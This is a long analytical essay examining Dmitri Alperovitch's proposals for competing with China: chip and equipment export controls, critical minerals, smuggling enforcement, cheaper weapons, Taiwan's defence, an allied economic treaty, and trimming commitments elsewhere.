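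The threat to TSMC's factories seems sound, because it would deny them to China without requiring anyone to win a battle. The threat to stop chip sales has a drawback, because chips last for years. China's existing phones and computers would go on working after a cut-off, and China could stockpile more chips beforehand. Chinese companies stockpiled AI chips when Washington tightened its rules on them, ordering more than $5 billion worth from Nvidia for 2023 and 2024.

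### Minerals and the 2025 retreat

Alperovitch told CyberWire that China refines roughly 90% of the world's critical minerals, though the share varies by mineral. He worries less about mining, because many countries have mines. He says refining is "not rocket science". The United States and its allies already know how to do it and could do it more cleanly than China, but they need to build the plants.

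The events of 2025 support his warning. In April the Trump administration placed new controls on chip-design software and on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it had reversed course, reportedly in return for China relaxing its own controls on critical minerals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also reports that China threatened to stop supplying rare earths to South Korean companies if they sold equipment containing those minerals to American military contractors.

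China therefore got American export controls lifted without a war, by using the kind of dependence that Alperovitch wants to end. If Washington cut off every Chinese chip factory before the new refineries were running, Beijing could use minerals against the United States again, and the ban might not last long enough to work. The mineral plan needs to come before the chip ban, or at least advance alongside it.

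### Skilled immigration

Alperovitch also wants the United States to admit more skilled immigrants. He points out that immigrants or their children founded or now run Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Apple, Tesla and SpaceX, and argues that each talented person who leaves China for America also weakens China. He told ChinaTalk that he could not have started CrowdStrike anywhere else, since American investors gave the company $25 million based on a slide presentation.

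Alperovitch would be much stricter in AI. He wants companies to use background checks and polygraphs to vet people who work on the most advanced models, as the government does for people who handle nuclear weapon designs. Schneider worried that such rules would scare away future founders and researchers. Alperovitch replied that many Chinese immigrants already pass these checks and work in American intelligence. That shows vetting is possible, but not how many researchers would choose another country instead. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened to revoke the visas of hundreds of thousands of Chinese students, which would drive away the people Alperovitch hopes to attract.

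### The April 2026 testimony

By the time Alperovitch testified on 16 April 2026, AI had become the centre of his argument. He told the committee that computing power is the main constraint on both countries, and that the United States still has a chokepoint there. He said the first country to build AI that can speed up its own improvement might gain a lead that the other could never close.

He therefore opposes granting any licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. He compares such sales to selling rockets to Moscow during the space race, and says that in 1962 nobody would have licensed even America's second-best rockets. He would deny "electronics of any type" to companies that the Pentagon has listed as linked to China's military, such as the internet company Tencent. He would also use civil penalties more often against companies that break the rules, because civil cases require less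 proof than criminal ones.

According to Alperovitch, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. American sales still grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, but sales from all other countries grew from about $8.2 billion to $46.5 billion. An American ban without allied support would therefore leave more than nine-tenths of China's imports untouched. Alperovitch wants Washington to persuade its partners to join a ban, and to use the foreign direct product rule if they refuse.

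He also described several smuggling cases. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over 400 Nvidia chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer with helping to divert servers to China in a scheme that had brought in about $2.5 billion since 2024.

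To catch smugglers, Alperovitch supports technology that lets exporters check where a chip is after they have sold it. He says this would not let anyone switch the chip off remotely, and that his own version would need no satellite receiver. He also wants cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to check who their customers are, because otherwise a Chinese company can train its models on chips in another country. His example was ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which planned to use advanced Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The US government has since issued a rule against such rentals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Finally, he wants the FBI to work with AI companies against distillation, in which Chinese developers send millions of questions to an American model and use its answers to train their own.

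### Which chips would China still buy?

In 2024 Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that he would sell China "almost any chip except the really advanced GPUs", the processors used for AI. Two years later he ridiculed the idea that selling those processors could make a rival "addicted" to American technology. Yet unidirectional entanglement is supposed to make China dependent on other American chips in a way that could fairly be called addiction.

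He treats AI chips differently because they could help China win the race that he thinks matters most, and a model that China had trained on them would still exist after sales stopped. The exception is consistent with the rest of the plan, but it leaves less for China to depend on. China could still buy processors and memory for phones, laptops, cars and machinery, as long as the buyer was not on the Pentagon's list. But China is getting better at making these chips itself. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, and if China meets its target for 2030, foreign companies will have only a fifth of its chip market.

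The rest of the plan therefore works only if the equipment ban succeeds. Threatening to withhold chips would give the United States little leverage if Chinese factories could still make most of what the country needs, but a great deal if they failed and China had to import even ordinary chips.

American AI services might create a more useful dependence than chips, because a company can cut off access to an online service at once, while chips already sold keep working. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that he would let Chinese customers use American models for harmless purposes, such as a scheduling app, but not for the military or for surveillance. The drawback is that any customer who can use a model can also try to copy it through distillation.

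Opponents of chip controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that refusing to sell chips to China only makes it develop its own technology faster, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. There is evidence for this. Huawei has built a research centre with about 30,000 employees to develop chipmaking equipment, and has hired engineers from ASML and its American rivals. The latest phase of a $50 billion state fund focuses on lithography machines and design software.

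Beijing already wanted to make its own chips before the export controls. Alperovitch points to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from the 2010s. Beijing has also turned down chips Washington was willing to sell. After Trump allowed exports of the H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 of the chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Selling China more chips would probably not have persuaded it to give up its plans. But China can also refuse the dependence Alperovitch wants to create, if it accepts slower progress.

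### Do chokepoints prevent wars?

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) offers some support for Alperovitch's approach. Pham and Scholten find that trade still discourages armed conflict, but the amount of trade matters less than whether a country depends on goods it can't get elsewhere. Russia redirected its energy exports after it invaded Ukraine, but China could not easily replace ASML's machines. Capturing TSMC would not help, because its factories also depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten therefore think TSMC's network of suppliers protects Taiwan better than the factories do.

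A theory from the political scientist Dale Copeland counts against Alperovitch's plan. Copeland argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to go on getting what they need, and that a dependent country that expects to lose access may start a war. Imperial Japan got oil in the Second World War by seizing the fields of what is now Indonesia. China could not get the chips it needs by conquest, which makes the danger smaller. Still, a government that has already lost access to chipmaking machines and expects to lose access to chips has less reason to hold back. To deter Xi, Washington would have to keep selling China something valuable and convince him that sales would continue as long as he left Taiwan alone. Alperovitch's equipment ban is unconditional, so Xi could not end it by behaving well.

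### Lessons from the Cold War

The United States and its allies tried something similar against the Soviet Union. From 1949 until 1994, a group called CoCom kept lists of technology that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Kumar believes that losing access to chip technology crippled Soviet efforts to build precision weapons and caused Moscow to lose the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives CoCom less credit. The Soviets stole or smuggled much of what they wanted, but their factory managers had to meet fixed quotas and had little reason to adopt new technology.

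The available estimates suggest that the controls gained the United States years rather than decades. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's export control programme thought they had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Today's best chipmaking machines may be harder to copy, and fewer companies make them. But Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they acquire.

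The allies also have more to lose this time. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom members still argued about Soviet trade, and in 1987 American analysts discovered that a Japanese company and a Norwegian one had sold the Soviets machinery that made their submarines quieter. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that controls hold up best when they are narrow, which suggests that a ban covering every Chinese chip factory would be hard to sustain.

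Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model alarmed American investors in January 2025. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats its success as a sign that controls are failing and may even encourage innovation. Alperovitch quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". These claims are compatible, since the controls made DeepSeek's work more expensive without preventing it. Controls that only delay China might be enough for Alperovitch if the delay covered the years in which he expects Xi to be most tempted to invade Taiwan.

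### Where American policy stands

The United States has moved both toward and away from Alperovitch's proposals. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent, which Alperovitch would bar from buying any electronics, was to get 150,000 of them.

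None of those chips had shipped by May. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipments, without explaining why. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed no further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

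Congress is moving the other way, with three bills that Alperovitch endorsed in his testimony. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track them, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected in July to a move to add the three measures to the annual defence bill. Support grew in November after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

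On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last the three bills needed to go into the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. They were not yet law as of 5 December. Alperovitch wants a permanent ban that also covers the H200.

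## Arms, allies and fewer commitments elsewhere

Alperovitch doesn't expect economic pressure alone to deter Xi, so he also wants the United States and Taiwan to be able to sink an invasion fleet, and he wants allies who would help. He would pay for this out of the existing American defence budget of about $900 billion, by buying cheaper weapons and doing less in Europe and the Middle East.

### Cheaper weapons in larger numbers

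Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon favours weapons that are excellent but too expensive to buy in useful numbers. One example is the hypersonic missile, which is hard to shoot down because it flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. He puts its price at roughly $60 million (the book's figure is $56 million, according to Diplomatic Courier). A Tomahawk, an ordinary cruise missile, costs about $2 million. Fifteen Tomahawks would cost half as much as one hypersonic missile, and he thinks they could overwhelm most air-defence sites if they arrived together. He would continue research on hypersonic missiles but buy none until the price falls.

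The arithmetic supports his argument even if most of the Tomahawks fail. For $60 million, the United States could buy 30 Tomahawks. If defenders shot down 95% of them, the chance of at least one getting through would still be about 79%, assuming each missile's chance is independent of the others. A single hypersonic missile would need to be about 80% reliable to do better.

But speed and launch space matter as well as price. A Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,000 miles, long enough for a ship or mobile launcher to move, while a hypersonic missile takes about 15 minutes. Thirty Tomahawks would also fill about a third of a destroyer's launch tubes. His argument works best for fixed targets, such as runways.

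His other example is the Navy's new Ford-class aircraft carrier. He says it costs nearly $14 billion a ship, compared with $4 billion for the older Nimitz class, but does not provide 3.5 times the value. The comparison is unfair to the Ford, because the Navy bought its Nimitz-class ships over four decades, when a dollar was often worth much more. The Navy has put the cost of a Nimitz at about $8.5 billion in 2012 dollars. It built the first Ford mostly in the years around 2012, so a fairer ratio is about 1.6, though the Ford may still be poor value.

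Alperovitch blames high prices partly on a lack of competition. At a dinner in the 1990s, now known as the "last supper", Clinton administration officials told the big defence contractors to merge because the government would not keep funding them all. Alperovitch calls this a mistake. He says American shipyards now build about one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, when the Navy needs two or more. He does not explain in the interview how he would bring back lost suppliers, and buying in quantity won't bring them back if the same few companies get all the orders.

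Speakers were more optimistic about ammunition in *Flashpoints and High Stakes* (2024), a panel on the book at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, said the war in Ukraine had alerted Washington to the problem. Production of 155-millimetre artillery shells had been 14,000 a month, and he expected it to reach 100,000 in 2025. He thought munitions would stop being a critical American weakness within two to three years, though ships and aircraft would take longer. Alperovitch agreed, and mentioned an Air Force plan to buy long-range cruise missiles for $150,000 each, a price at which $60 million would buy 400.

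### What Taiwan should do

*World on the Brink* recommends that Washington press Taiwan to invest more in its own defence. Alperovitch dislikes setting the target as a share of GDP, since GDP is a poor guide to a government's budget and can fall in a recession. But Montgomery said Taiwan had raised its defence spending from 1.5% of GDP to 2.5%, compared with 3.3% in South Korea and 5.5% in Israel. He thought calls for 10% were unrealistic.

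American weapons also arrive late, so money is only part of the problem. Montgomery said Taiwan would wait nine years for its Harpoon anti-ship missiles. One ordered on the day of the panel, in June 2024, would arrive in 2033, after the period Alperovitch considers most dangerous. Montgomery first suspected that the delays were deliberate, but now blames "gross incompetence". He suggested giving Taiwan the US Navy's retired Harpoons, which would cost about a twentieth as much as new ones.

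Taiwan's politics can cause delays too. President Lai Ching-te's party lost control of the legislature in 2024. Ivan Kanapathy, a former White House official who helped Alperovitch develop the invasion scenario, warned the panel that this could affect defence spending. In November 2025 Lai proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion over eight years, and the next month the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms sales. The opposition held up Lai's budget into 2026.

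Alperovitch wants Taiwan to prepare to block or destroy the Port of Taipei, because his invasion scenario depends on China capturing it. This may be his most useful proposal and one of the cheapest. Taiwan could sink a container ship at the entrance, block the nearby river that leads to the government district, and wreck the runways. He took the idea from Ukraine, where in 2022 a fairly junior commander shelled the runways at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, without orders. The Russian troops who had planned to land there had to come by road. Alperovitch says this decided the whole war. That seems too much to attribute to one airfield, but the shelling did give Kyiv several more days to prepare.

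The panel's timing estimates show why the port matters. Kanapathy thought Washington would need about a month to decide and gather a coalition, and American forces would need about another month to fight their way in. Montgomery doubted that Taiwan could last more than two or three weeks once China had a port or airfield and controlled the sky. If both are right, the Americans would arrive more than a month too late unless Taiwan kept the Chinese out of its ports.

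Kanapathy pointed out that China could pretend to attack, wait for Taiwan to destroy a port that cost it billions, and then withdraw. He thinks only Taiwan's president could order the demolition. Alperovitch worries that the order might not reach the right people. Taiwan could reduce the risk by starting with measures it can undo, since clearing a sunken ship is easier than rebuilding a demolished harbour.

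Alperovitch also wants to send American generals to Taiwan. He says the island's military has been living "in a bubble" because Washington has not let serving generals talk officially to its officers since breaking off relations with Taiwan, even though Congress has passed a law allowing visits. He considers a one-star general's visit less provocative than House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's trip in 2022, and far more useful. But he would not station combat troops there unless an invasion looked weeks away and nothing else could stop it. Montgomery would go further, with regular rotations of Marines, bunkers of American weapons and about 1,000 American trainers on the island, up from between 250 and 350.

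Alperovitch's riskiest proposal is a diplomatic response to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan would declare independence, and Washington would give Beijing 24 hours to lift the blockade before recognising Taiwan's independence. Beijing would then have brought about what it most wants to prevent. He doesn't believe a blockade would make Taiwan surrender, and cites Leningrad and Sarajevo, which held out through years of siege.

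Threatening to recognise Taiwan might deter Beijing from starting a blockade, but carrying out the threat could provoke an invasion, as Templeman fears a formal American guarantee would. The threat is also poorly suited to a quarantine, because recognising Taiwan over a few customs inspections would look like an overreaction and many allies would probably refuse to join in.

### The Treaty of Allied Market Economies

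China often punishes countries through trade. It put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. *Improving NATO's Economic Resilience* (Reddy, 2025) describes how Lithuania's trade with China fell after it let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021. The European Union turned to trade measures, but NATO stayed out because economic security is mostly outside its remit.

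Alperovitch's answer is his treaty for joint punishment, which he described to CyberWire as "sort of an economic NATO". A group that included the United States, Japan and Germany could hurt China's economy in a way Lithuania can't alone. If Beijing believed the group would act, it might never start using economic coercion. The former NATO secretary-general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, had already proposed an "economic Article 5" for democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

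Punishing China would cost the members money, because their importers would pay more for Chinese goods and their exporters would lose sales if China retaliated. A large member might sell China $100 billion of goods a year. If it joined the punishment to help a small member that had lost $300 million of exports, and lost only 1% of its own sales to China, it would lose $1 billion, more than three times as much as the small member. Sending the small member money would be cheaper. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney has raised the idea of a joint fund to compensate victims, but warns that such efforts might not cover all the losses.

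A member that wanted to avoid paying could also argue that a case was not coercion, because China can hold up goods at customs without announcing its purpose. The Studies Centre therefore wants a group of governments to agree on how to tell coercion from ordinary trade disputes before they plan a response.

Alperovitch argues against ending all trade with China partly because allies are reluctant to choose between Washington and Beijing. That reluctance points to the same weakness in the treaty, which would ask them to make that choice, though for a narrower purpose and a shorter time. The treaty might work better if each member promised something small and specific in advance, such as a fixed tariff on an agreed list of Chinese goods, so that no member had to make a hard decision during a crisis.

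Another problem is that the treaty, read literally, could oblige its members to retaliate against the United States. Alperovitch says it should punish "any aggressor", and the United States has been threatening its own allies with tariffs since 2025. *Strategic Techno Economic Agreements* (Ezell and Balbontin, 2026) notes that some American tariffs on friends have been higher than those on China. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Coercion*, Canada, South Korea, the EU and Southeast Asian countries are responding by diversifying their suppliers and making other trade agreements.

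In April 2025 Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States should use tariffs on friendly countries "very sparingly", and that he wished Trump would rebalance trade more gently. He also regrets that America left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, in 2017. He thinks Barack Obama could have got it through Congress by presenting it openly as a deal against China. Kanapathy disagreed, because both main presidential candidates had campaigned against it in 2016.

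### Would the allies stay?

In the book, Alperovitch describes taking part in a war game in which longtime allies abandon the United States after China takes Taiwan. Sean Durns, reviewing the book for the Washington Examiner, concludes that many of America's friends might prove to be "of the fair-weather variety". The war game supports Alperovitch's claim that losing Taiwan would mean losing Asia, but it only shows what the players found believable. He offers better evidence in Splinter's *America’s New Cold War with China*, where he reports that officials from the region have told him they would have to accommodate Beijing, but governments that rely on American protection have a reason to tell Americans this.

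Fear of China can also lead countries to arm themselves. Montgomery said Japan's senior leaders now see an attack on Taiwan as a threat to Japan's existence and are raising defence spending to about $75 billion. If Taiwan fell after the United States had stayed out, Japan might give in or arm itself even faster, and the war game can't show which.

Allies might also hold back during a war. Alperovitch told the FDD panel that in China's place he would warn Tokyo and Manila that he would bomb them if a single missile came from their territory. He expects Japan to let American forces fight from its bases, but is much less sure of the Philippines. Montgomery thought losing the Philippine bases would hurt but not be decisive, and that China would hesitate to strike Japan for fear of bringing Japanese forces into the war.

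### Saying no to distractions

In the chapter on distractions, Alperovitch writes that "America needs to admit it can't do everything and can't be everywhere." He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States can no longer fight two major wars at once. In a war with China, he said, most U.S. forces in Europe would leave for the Pacific, and the United States could not rescue the Baltic states if Putin attacked them. He has told Europeans this for years, and he agrees with the Trump administration that Europe must be able to defend itself.

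Alperovitch would not abandon Ukraine, partly because that would offend European allies that Washington needs against China. But he complains that Washington never defined its goals in the war and let Kyiv decide what counts as victory. He argues that Russia has objectively already lost, and he wants a working relationship with Moscow to reduce the risk of nuclear war and make it harder for China to exploit Russia's weakness. He would resist Iran's regional aggression and delay an Iranian nuclear weapon for as long as possible. According to The Bulwark, he accepts that Iran might eventually get one.

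The Bulwark's reviewer thinks this approach has already failed. He argues that the weak response to Russia's seizure of Crimea opened the way to its invasion of eastern Ukraine, that American reluctance let Russia and Iran save Syria's dictator, and that the withdrawal from Afghanistan probably emboldened both countries. He thinks China would soon have moved against Taiwan if Ukraine had fallen quickly in 2022. He also calls the claim that Russia has lost "fatuous", because its economy is growing and it is rearming. Montgomery, who shares Alperovitch's focus on the Pacific, told the panel that dropping Ukraine would save $40 billion or $50 billion a year but would leave Japan and Taiwan wondering what it would take for Washington to drop them too.

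The reviewer is right that allies notice when the United States withdraws, but he uses history selectively. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, when large American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Commitments in one region evidently didn't deter aggression in another, and they may have made that aggression less risky by keeping American forces busy.

Alperovitch told CyberWire that he does not want to abandon other regions. He would ask of any commitment whether it is important enough to take attention away from China and whether it helps deter China. He admits that judging everything by one rivalry led to terrible mistakes in the first Cold War, above all Vietnam. His questions are sensible, but they don't settle the argument about Ukraine. The reviewer could answer yes to both, arguing that Ukraine's resistance has made Xi more cautious, while someone who wanted to stop sending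 weapons could say that Taiwan needs them more.

Peter Harris finds a similar problem in the book as a whole. In his Australian Institute of International Affairs review, he notes that Alperovitch says America can't solve every crisis, but that in the next paragraph Alperovitch tells it to focus on "winning" the peace, the economic competition, the technological race and allies. That list rules out almost nothing. Alperovitch sets priorities better in the military chapters, because he names things he would not buy. He needs to rule out more in foreign policy, where he mostly asks for smaller ambitions and more help from friendly countries.

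### The Iran war and the Trump-Xi meetings

The 2026 war with Iran is hard to reconcile with the chapter on distractions, and judging it by Alperovitch's two questions gives a mixed result. A president who is willing to use force may worry Beijing. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that Trump's killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 had deterred Iran, and that Trump's unpredictability could unnerve China too. But each interceptor fired at an Iranian missile leaves one fewer to protect ships and bases in the Pacific until it is replaced. Kanapathy was already worried in 2024 that the Navy was firing SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors in the Red Sea faster than industry could replace them. The loss of interceptors probably matters more for deterring an invasion of Taiwan, because Xi can count them more easily than he can judge Trump's resolve.

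Trump also met Xi in May and September 2026. Alperovitch does not object to talks or even to détente, but he wants Taiwan made safe first, as West Berlin was before the détente of the 1970s. By his reasoning, good relations between Trump and Xi are worth little if Taiwan's defences stop improving, and would do harm if Washington gave up arms sales to get them.

### The missing politics

In Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski sympathises with Alperovitch's decision to leave American politics out of the book, because it keeps the strategy clear. But politics explains much of what Alperovitch wants to fix. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon buys the wrong weapons partly because of lobbying and the wish of members of Congress to keep factories in their districts, though he thinks the national obsession with the most advanced technology matters more. A new defence secretary might change that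 preference for advanced technology, but members of Congress would still protect the factories.

Congress also tends to combine the priorities that Alperovitch wants to rank. He says that aid for Ukraine passed in 2024, although many Republicans opposed it, because its supporters added aid for Taiwan "as a sweetener".

Alperovitch told Splinter that political will is "the big question mark". He is reassured that Americans have been more divided before and have usually united against a serious threat, and that both parties see China as one. But the parties have not agreed on what to give up to counter it. He wants the president to tell the public plainly that the country is in a cold war, which he believes would settle many of these arguments quickly. Americans understood that they were in the first Cold War, yet they still spent years fighting in Vietnam.
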